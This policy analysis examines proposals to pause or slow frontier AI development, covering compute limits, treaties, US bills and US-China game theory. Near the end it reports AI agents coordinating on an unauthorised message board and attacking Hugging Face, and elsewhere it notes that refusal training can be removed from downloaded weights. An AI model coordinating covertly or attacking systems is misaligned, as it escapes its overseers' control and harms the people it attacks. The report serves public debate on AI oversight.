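In MIRI's account, a disaster that governments recognise as a warning might trigger a short pause, which would give them time to arrange a long one. Governments might also act without a warning, since the first disaster could leave no chance to respond. The United States could begin alone if it were confident that other countries' systems were not yet dangerous, and use its own pause to bargain for a global one. Narrow AI systems, such as those for medical research, could continue.

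MIRI has also drafted a model treaty, which Bourgon said would prevent people from creating superintelligence until they can do so safely. To verify the treaty, MIRI proposes monitoring advanced chips, restricting the publication of algorithms that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steering leading researchers towards safer work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop any training run above a fixed amount of compute. It combines controls in the hardware, a registry that follows chips from factory to user, and laws on who may make, buy and use them. Governments would only have to agree on the compute limit and check that training runs stay under it. They would not have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, or wait for a test to find them. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will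 may not exist.

A third design is based on breakout time, an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. An AI version would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would still need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated AI research or the ability to help someone create a deadly virus. Even if the estimate were three times too long, a three-year margin would leave a year to catch the team.

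Governments could trade one limit against another, for example by allowing a stronger model but halving the number of chips anyone may hold. If someone published a better algorithm, governments could tighten the limits again, or even order companies to destroy the weights of their strongest models. Such an order would not work for weights that outsiders have already downloaded. If the best open models were eight months behind the frontier, destroying every closed model would set a violator back by at most about eight months at the present pace.

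Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb, because a better AI model can speed up research on the next one, while enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. Progress may therefore be fastest just before AI becomes dangerous. Even a good measure of breakout time does not keep countries in an agreement, as the United States showed when it left the Iran deal in 2018.

A treaty could combine all three designs. It could create the institutions described in MIRI's off switch proposal, have inspectors check compliance with a compute ceiling, and have governments use breakout time to decide where to set that ceiling.

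### How better algorithms weaken a halt

The main weakness of a limit on compute is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less of it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose that the leading company stops and a rival with less compute carries on. If H is the halving time in months and s is the rival's compute as a share of what the leader used, the rival catches up after

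t = H × log₂(1/s)

To catch up, a rival with 10 per cent of the compute needs algorithms that are ten times as efficient. That takes 3.3 halvings of the compute required, or about 27 months. A rival with 1 per cent needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. The table shows how many months it takes to catch up at three rates of progress.

| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 16 months |
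|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 27 | 53 |
| 1% | 27 | 53 | 106 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 80 | 159 |

The formula assumes that the rival starts with the leader's methods and never gets more chips. If the rival starts a year behind in methods, it needs an extra year to catch up. If its compute doubles every year, the 27-month estimate falls to 16 months and the 53-month estimate falls to 32. This is why many plans restrict the production of chips as well as their use.

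A pause would probably slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers test ideas by training models, and the benefits of some improvements appear only in large experiments. Companies would also have less reason to pay for methods they could not use. But the slowdown would have to be large for a ten-year pause to hold. Better algorithms now halve the compute needed for a given capability every 8 months. That time would have to rise to 18 months against a rival with 1 per cent of the leader's compute, and to 36 months against a rival with 10 per cent.

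AI could have the opposite effect. The 2024 estimate predates most of AI's help with research, and METR has since found that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If algorithms everywhere improved twice as fast, the halving time would be four months and the catch-up times in the second column would fall by half. A pause that banned only large training runs would let companies use thousands of copies of their existing models to develop better algorithms. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers instruct their models to refuse such work, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can train it to ignore the instruction.

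Governments would also have to keep lowering any ceiling on compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, the ceiling would need to fall by about 65 per cent a year to keep out models of that ability. After 53 months, a limit of 10^25 operations would have fallen to 10^23, and inspectors would have many more computers to watch. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the ceiling, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. They add that these tests are still imprecise, so the panel should leave a large safety margin.

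Barnett and colleagues also consider halting the production of new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify a halt, because chip factories are large and fragile. They write that this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research. That estimate looks optimistic. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, existing chips would become a hundred times as productive in 53 months, matching the growth in compute that forecasters had expected by 2030. The delay would last for decades only if a shortage of chips dramatically slowed research.

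### Policing ideas

Governments can check for chips by inspecting buildings, but to control research they would have to watch people, because an important algorithm may fit on one page and a researcher can carry it in their head. To find a secret project, officials might track where leading researchers live and who employs them. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of research, they might have to monitor researchers' computers. Barnett and colleagues list all these measures and see no technical obstacle to tracking people, though there are moral and legal objections to it.

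Governments would also find it hard to define which research to ban. A faster way to multiply matrices makes AI training cheaper, but it also helps weather forecasters and engineers. A ban broad enough to cover such work would restrict much ordinary computer science, and researchers could evade a narrower one by describing the same work differently.

Barnett and colleagues see this as a reason to control chips early. They expect that if governments wait until dangerous AI has spread, they will need much more invasive measures, and even these might fail. The catch-up table partly supports this view. At the present halving time, reducing a hidden project's share of compute from 10 per cent to 1 per cent delays it by nearly 27 months, without any need to monitor researchers' email. For a much longer delay, governments would have to find even smaller collections of chips or slow the research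 itself.

### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted this work to build on existing monitoring of new models. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

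The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by early August, according to the blogger Simon Willison. On the first evening, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn and reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Support was much stronger among the labs' leaders, with signatories including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

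Companies as well as staff supported the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company also gives up less by asking for government tools than by pausing on its own. Still, the companies were asking the government to build tools that could later restrain them.

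The modest request made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that better security and oversight would help much once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that the letter did not define the pacing tools it asked for.

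The government responded indirectly. The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slower pace, President Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", Stanciuc reported. Soon afterwards, the White House and the companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments.

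### What American officials could stop

American officials can already get some AI models suspended or delayed. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised similar concerns. These cases show that the government can act quickly, but it did so with few published rules. Both cases involved finished models, so it is unclear whether the government could stop a training run.

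The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary and adds no power to halt AI development. In December, the White House gave companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could provide evidence to support a halt, but someone else would have to order it.

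Congress is considering stronger powers, though none of the bills had become law by 4 December. In July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill covers systems the department considers capable of "catastrophic harm".

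Three broader bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies. They would test models before the companies used them internally as well as before release.

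Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let the regulator require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders under the act almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face limits on growth until the middle of 2028. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. During that time, the government could order a halt but would have little new information to help it decide when to do so.

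Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill of its own. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In November, Amodei called for an administrative process instead.

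All these measures apply to companies subject to American law. They could form the American part of an international off switch, but none would let the US and other governments see what laboratories in each other's countries were training.

### How officials could abuse these powers

A government that can halt AI development can also decide who gets to have AI. It could approve the models of friendly companies and delay those of their rivals, or stop everyone else while its own military continued. Officials who track researchers to find secret projects could use the same records to follow critics. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

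MIRI replies that any safe way to develop advanced AI puts control in fewer hands. It considers the risk of permanent authoritarian rule fairly small if many countries build the off switch together, and greater if one country races ahead and then imposes a halt on the rest. This is a reasonable argument about power between states, but a joint off switch would give less protection to people within them, because an authoritarian government could join the treaty and use its inspections as an excuse to watch its own scientists.

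Some of the problems are already visible in the United States, where the government's powers are still modest. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. A columnist at Semafor criticised the secrecy but thought there was little to hide yet, because the methods were so new.

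The testers' independence is also in doubt. They work at a Commerce Department centre that is supposed to be independent, but the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This does not prove that anyone has changed a test result, but companies or foreign governments will be less willing to obey an order to stop if they suspect that models pass or fail for political reasons.

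Publishing the White House's AI framework would help. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocacy groups in September, asked Trump to release it. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) had made a similar request on behalf of senators in August, calling for a public framework, set out in law, that would tell companies what to expect and still let the government act quickly against genuine risks.

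The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and would reserve emergency orders for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could still adopt stronger protections. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing, which would make it harder for one government office to control the results.

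Technology could limit how much inspectors see. An automated auditor might check a company's training runs and report only violations, so that officials never learned its trade secrets or read its researchers' messages. Barnett and colleagues list this idea among the measures without a working prototype. For now, the simplest way to protect privacy is to inspect large data centres and leave home computers alone, which is possible only while dangerous AI still needs such a data centre.

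Legal safeguards can also make a halt too slow. If officials had to prove an imminent catastrophe in court before they could act, a dangerous system might spread during the hearing. A law could instead let an emergency order take effect immediately and expire within a few weeks unless a court upheld it. A mistaken or corrupt order would still stop a company's work for those weeks, but officials could not extend the halt without the court's approval.

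## Whether competition between countries defeats the case for slowing down

American officials can order American companies to stop but have no such power over laboratories in China. Many people therefore object that slowing down would only change who builds the most dangerous systems first. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States paused for two years and China didn't, China would be ahead for at least the second year.

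On this view, moving fast improves safety, because whoever develops advanced AI first decides how much testing is enough, and that should be the more careful side. The winner might also gain lasting power over everyone else, so it should be a democracy. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) summarises a version of this argument from Scott Alexander, in which campaigns for caution mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies and leave the outcome to more reckless people. The US government makes a similar argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

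Competition between countries is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone for longer than its lead. Whether it also counts against both countries slowing down depends on what each would do if it expected the other to slow down.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A classic arms race works this way. Two countries would save money if neither built more missiles, but each wants to build them, either to get ahead of a rival that doesn't or to keep up with one that does. To stop building, they need something that changes their incentives, such as a treaty with inspectors.

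In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing, so each wants to do what the other does. The hunters need to trust each other, but nobody has to enforce the deal, because neither gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

Carlsmith argues that AI development could be a stag hunt because a catastrophe would be very bad even for the country that caused it. In his example, a government thinks the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

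He doesn't say how much each surviving world is worth, so finishing the calculation takes an extra assumption that is not in his essay. Suppose that the government values a world order led by itself at 1, one led by its rival at v, and a shared one at the midpoint, while extinction is worth 0. If both rush, each wins half the time. The expected values for the government are:

- both slow down: 0.9 × (1 + v)/2
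- it rushes and the rival slows down: 0.5
- both rush: 0.25 + 0.2v
- it slows down and the rival rushes: 0.4v

Slowing down is the government's best choice only if it is confident enough that its rival will slow down too. The last column of the table shows how confident it must be.

| Value of the rival's order (v) | Both slow down | Rush alone | Both rush | Slow down alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
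| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Rushing is always best |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 11% |

When v is 0.5, the game is a stag hunt. If the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 0.675 and rushing only 0.5. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.35 and slowing down only 0.2. When v is 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma because rushing is better whatever the rival does, although the government would still prefer a joint slowdown to a race. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a v of about 0.11, so a government that thinks its rival's order would be worth at least about a ninth as much as its own has reason to slow down if it trusts the rival to do the same.

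Carlsmith points out that predictions can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If each government announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will race, even if both would have kept an agreement.

### How far to trust the figures

The result depends on how much safer a slowdown makes AI. When v is 0.5, slowing down together is better than rushing alone only if it brings the risk of extinction below 33 per cent. If safety research would achieve little in the extra time, being able to trust a rival to slow down too does not give a country a reason to wait.

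It also depends on the starting risk. Suppose a government thinks the risk is 10 per cent if it rushes and 2 per cent if both countries slow down. It should then slow down alongside its rival only if v is above 0.84. So people who think AI is fairly safe can have a consistent reason to race, even against a rival they trust.

A government that sees no risk is even harder to deal with. It expects a joint slowdown and a race to be equally good, so if delay had any drawback, it would refuse even an agreement that inspectors could enforce. Carlsmith notes that one such government makes the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

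The simple game may also make racing look too attractive. It assumes that when both countries rush, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If both countries finish their systems and the two systems fail independently, the risk of extinction is 80 per cent. If v is 0.5, rushing against a rushing rival is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 from slowing down while the rival rushes. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, in which slowing down is the only sensible choice for both sides.

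A government that is ahead needs more confidence in its rival before it agrees to slow down. When v is 0.5, a government that expects to win a race 80 per cent of the time still prefers a joint slowdown, but it has to be 58 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate, instead of 46 per cent. One that expects to lose 80 per cent of the time needs to be only 26 per cent confident.

Real governments also don't choose once and for all. They can slow down for a month, watch what the rival does, and speed up again. That makes trusting the rival much less risky, provided they can see its large training runs.

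### Grace's case against the arms-race picture

Grace reaches a similar conclusion with simpler games. In her arms race, a player gives up one unit to build weapons, and a player who builds them alone takes all ten of the other's units. In a "suicide race", if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. In a "safety-or-suicide race", building destroys everything half the time and otherwise works like the arms race.

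| Game | Neither builds | Build alone | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% chance of doom | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

With these payoffs, building is best whatever the rival does if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other. Above 90 per cent, not building is best whatever the rival does. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little. What matters is that the more dangerous AI is, the weaker the argument for racing to build it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can't use China's efforts as a reason to build it first.

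Grace also models players who divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety. A player who puts all their effort into safety has no chance of winning, but their safety work is half as useful to the rival as it is to them. In the model, this is still the player's best choice, though many people would expect racing to be better, because making the certain winner half safe is better than having an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

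This depends on the rival using the safety research. Grace says the models are flawed in many ways and that plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. She claims only that it is far from obvious that a country should race.

She argues from history that countries often hold back from a technology without a treaty. Almost nobody pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although doing so might give a country an advantage. A researcher in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Governments with similar interests can arrive at similar rules separately. She adds that if fear of China is stopping the United States from limiting AI, China is in an excellent position to propose limits for both countries.

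### The best case that it is a race

Human cloning is a weak precedent for slowing down AI, because it would take decades to give a country any advantage, whereas better AI could help a country's armed forces and hackers within months.

A stronger argument for racing is that countries can hide some research from their rivals. Even if the United States and China agreed to limit chips and could verify it, each would still suspect the other of secretly improving its algorithms. Carlsmith worries that both would then have reason to race on algorithms alone, even if both governments were convinced that AI could cause extinction. He compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while the treaty was in force.

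A joint slowdown may also hurt the leading country more than the follower. In practice, it would give the follower time to catch up, though an agreement could in principle keep every country in its current position. International inspectors who checked the leader's safety work might pass its methods on. The leader could reasonably refuse such a deal even if it accepted everything Carlsmith and Grace say about the risk.

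These arguments are strongest for secret research and weakest for the largest training runs, because those need data centres that other countries can find. They also don't rule out a short slowdown. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition limiting compute could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

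### What an authoritarian victory would mean

If a democracy gives up its lead, an authoritarian government might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Some of them consider dictatorship far less bad than extinction. Others doubt that any government could control a superintelligence, in which case it makes no difference which government builds it. Carlsmith is not persuaded that either reason justifies ignoring the danger.

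In the game above, this dispute is about the size of v. If the rival's order would be permanent and brutal, v could be close to 0, and cooperation would need enforcement. v could even be negative, meaning that the rival's order would be worse than extinction. If v were below −0.8, the government would prefer a race to a joint slowdown, because it would place almost no value on a world shared with such a rival.

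Grace suggests that v might be close to 1, arguing that any humans with a vast intelligence at their disposal probably have a similar chance of creating a good future. She reports that friends disagree, saying a foolish government might lock in its present values before thinking them through. Nobody knows which view is right, and China's leaders can ask the same question about American dominance.

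Some writers want the democracies to win first and restrain AI afterwards. Carlsmith describes a plan that Amodei published in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. To bring other countries into its system, the coalition would pressure them with the resulting military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal that year. The United States, once it was clearly going to win, would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and offer them a share of the benefits, in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

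These plans require little trust at the start, but the leader has to race towards the most dangerous stage and still have enough time to be careful when it gets there. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a rival that expects to lose permanently also has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Carlsmith is most concerned about restraint that depends on one country or coalition, even a democratic one, having AI-powered military dominance.

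### Whether states would sabotage each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone's survival, and one that kept control could threaten everyone else. They therefore expect states to disable any project that seems close to a monopoly on superintelligence, and think that the threat of such attacks could restrain everyone. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

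A state could respond to a rival's crash programme with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Governments that expect this response have less reason to start such a programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors think an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

In the worked game, even a modest threat of sabotage can be enough to deter a government from racing alone. When v is 0, rushing alone is worth only 0.05 more than a joint slowdown. Suppose sabotage stopped a lone racer half the time and, when it succeeded, restored the joint slowdown. A government would then do better to hold back if each failed attempt to race left it more than 0.05 worse off than the joint slowdown. But this calculation leaves out the chance that an attack would start a war.

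*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is attractive but probably wouldn't last. Large projects with state support may become very hard to hack, and AI-driven surveillance could make it easier to catch saboteurs. States could then threaten each other's projects only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would have to decide whether to risk war over a data centre, probably with poor information about what was happening inside.

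Carlsmith also finds the arrangement unstable, though he counts it as an advantage that it could emerge without negotiation. He suggests that countries could use the same threat to support an agreement, for example by building their approved data centres where the other side could strike them. If one country threw out the inspectors, the other would still have a way to stop it. This approach would not help against a small team improving algorithms in secret, and it would require each government to leave some of its most valuable property open to attack.

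### How far apart American and Chinese AI are

The gap between the two countries' models is uncertain. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is a chief executive's estimate, and neither country can see all of the other's unreleased work. If METR's time horizons doubled every four months, a lead of that size would let American models do tasks roughly three to eight times as long.

Chinese models are already useful in serious work. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Delangue thinks it is riskier for a few companies and countries to hold power over AI than for AI itself to be powerful.

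Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which he called second-tier. China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own chips. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further on 16 November, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

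Export controls could make a slowdown easier by lengthening the American lead, but they could also make an agreement harder. When Xi Jinping went to Washington in September, looser chip controls were among his main requests. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the United States will lose some of its ability to restrain Chinese AI without China's consent.

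### What the two governments have agreed

In public, President Trump has rejected international control of AI. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI development must always be under human control.

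American and Chinese officials had already started to talk. Bessent had met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that week and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI. Roytburg notes that the proposal resembled part of what Amodei asked of the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei wanted countries to begin with agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then set up a global alert system.

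After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups.

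*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

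Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

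The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include this agreement. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

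China has published a general statement by Xi in favour of human control, similar to Ding's earlier remark about brakes. The statement sets no limits or deadlines and provides for no inspections. The United States has published its commitment to a dialogue and an incident channel. Even the spoken agreement on military AI would not slow the training of more capable models, because a country can keep humans in charge of its weapons while racing to build superintelligence.

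The incident channel could still help, because a frank report of a serious accident might convince a government that doubts the risk, and several years of honest use could build trust. So far, though, neither government has given the other much reason to be 46 per cent confident that it would slow down.

China and the United States are also seeking support in separate forums. In July, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

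## How proposed pauses are judged by their uses, side effects and end

If the United States and China came to trust each other, they would still have to agree on what to stop and when to start again. People who call for a pause in AI often mean very different things by it. Any proposal needs answers to six questions:

1. What starts the pause?
2. What does it stop?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. What is the time for?
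5. What harm may it do?
6. What ends it?

### Three proposals

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Amodei thinks made little sense at the time. FLI asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

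In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon all signed (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

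Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process, and would ban superintelligence permanently. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

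| Question | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | Sanders and Casar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | Nothing further; it starts at once | Nothing further; it starts at once | Congress passes the bill |
| What does it stop? | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Advanced AI development for a time, superintelligence for good |
| Whom does it bind? | All laboratories, by choice or by government order | Not stated, though the aim is worldwide | Anyone under American law, with treaties to follow |
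| What is the time for? | Safety protocols, audits and regulators | Not stated | Setting up an agency, rules and reviews |
| What harm may it do? | Laboratories that ignore it gain on the rest | Nobody can show that it is time to lift the ban | Foreign rivals gain, and the ban may catch existing models |
| What ends it? | Six months or more | Scientific consensus and public support | For the pause, a working agency with rules; for the ban, nothing |

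None of the three waits for a further warning. Sanders thinks the attack on Hugging Face was enough of a warning. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), he quotes Ajeya Cotra, who independently investigated the attack and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

AI companies have preferred to make conditional promises to pause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This criticism was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August, though only for two weeks.

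It is hard to define what a pause should stop. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests measuring a model's power by the compute used to train it. Sanders and Casar instead define superintelligence by ability, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models arguably meet that definition already. Unless Congress narrowed it, the permanent ban could apply to products that millions of people use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction.

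### What followed the 2023 letter

No leading laboratory paused. Within days, a campaign group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI, according to FLI. Pranksters added false names to the list of signatories, and some of the real signatories hedged. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

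FLI admitted that the measures it wanted, such as new regulators and a system for auditing models, would take longer than six months. It hoped a pause would build the political will for them. But FLI didn't say in the letter what should happen if the six months ended without agreement on safety protocols.

The idea later gained more support. By early 2026 Demis Hassabis had said he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes both men and the 2023 letter. The letter may have made such statements easier to make, but the large gains in AI capability over those three years probably mattered more.

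### Pause to do what?

Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face when he called for a pause. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause to make sure the AI systems about to speed up AI research were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors".

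Amodei had the same objection to the 2023 letter, but he thinks studying existing models is now a good answer to it. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. Tech Times UK reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. Researchers could not have studied that kind of group behaviour in the models of 2023.

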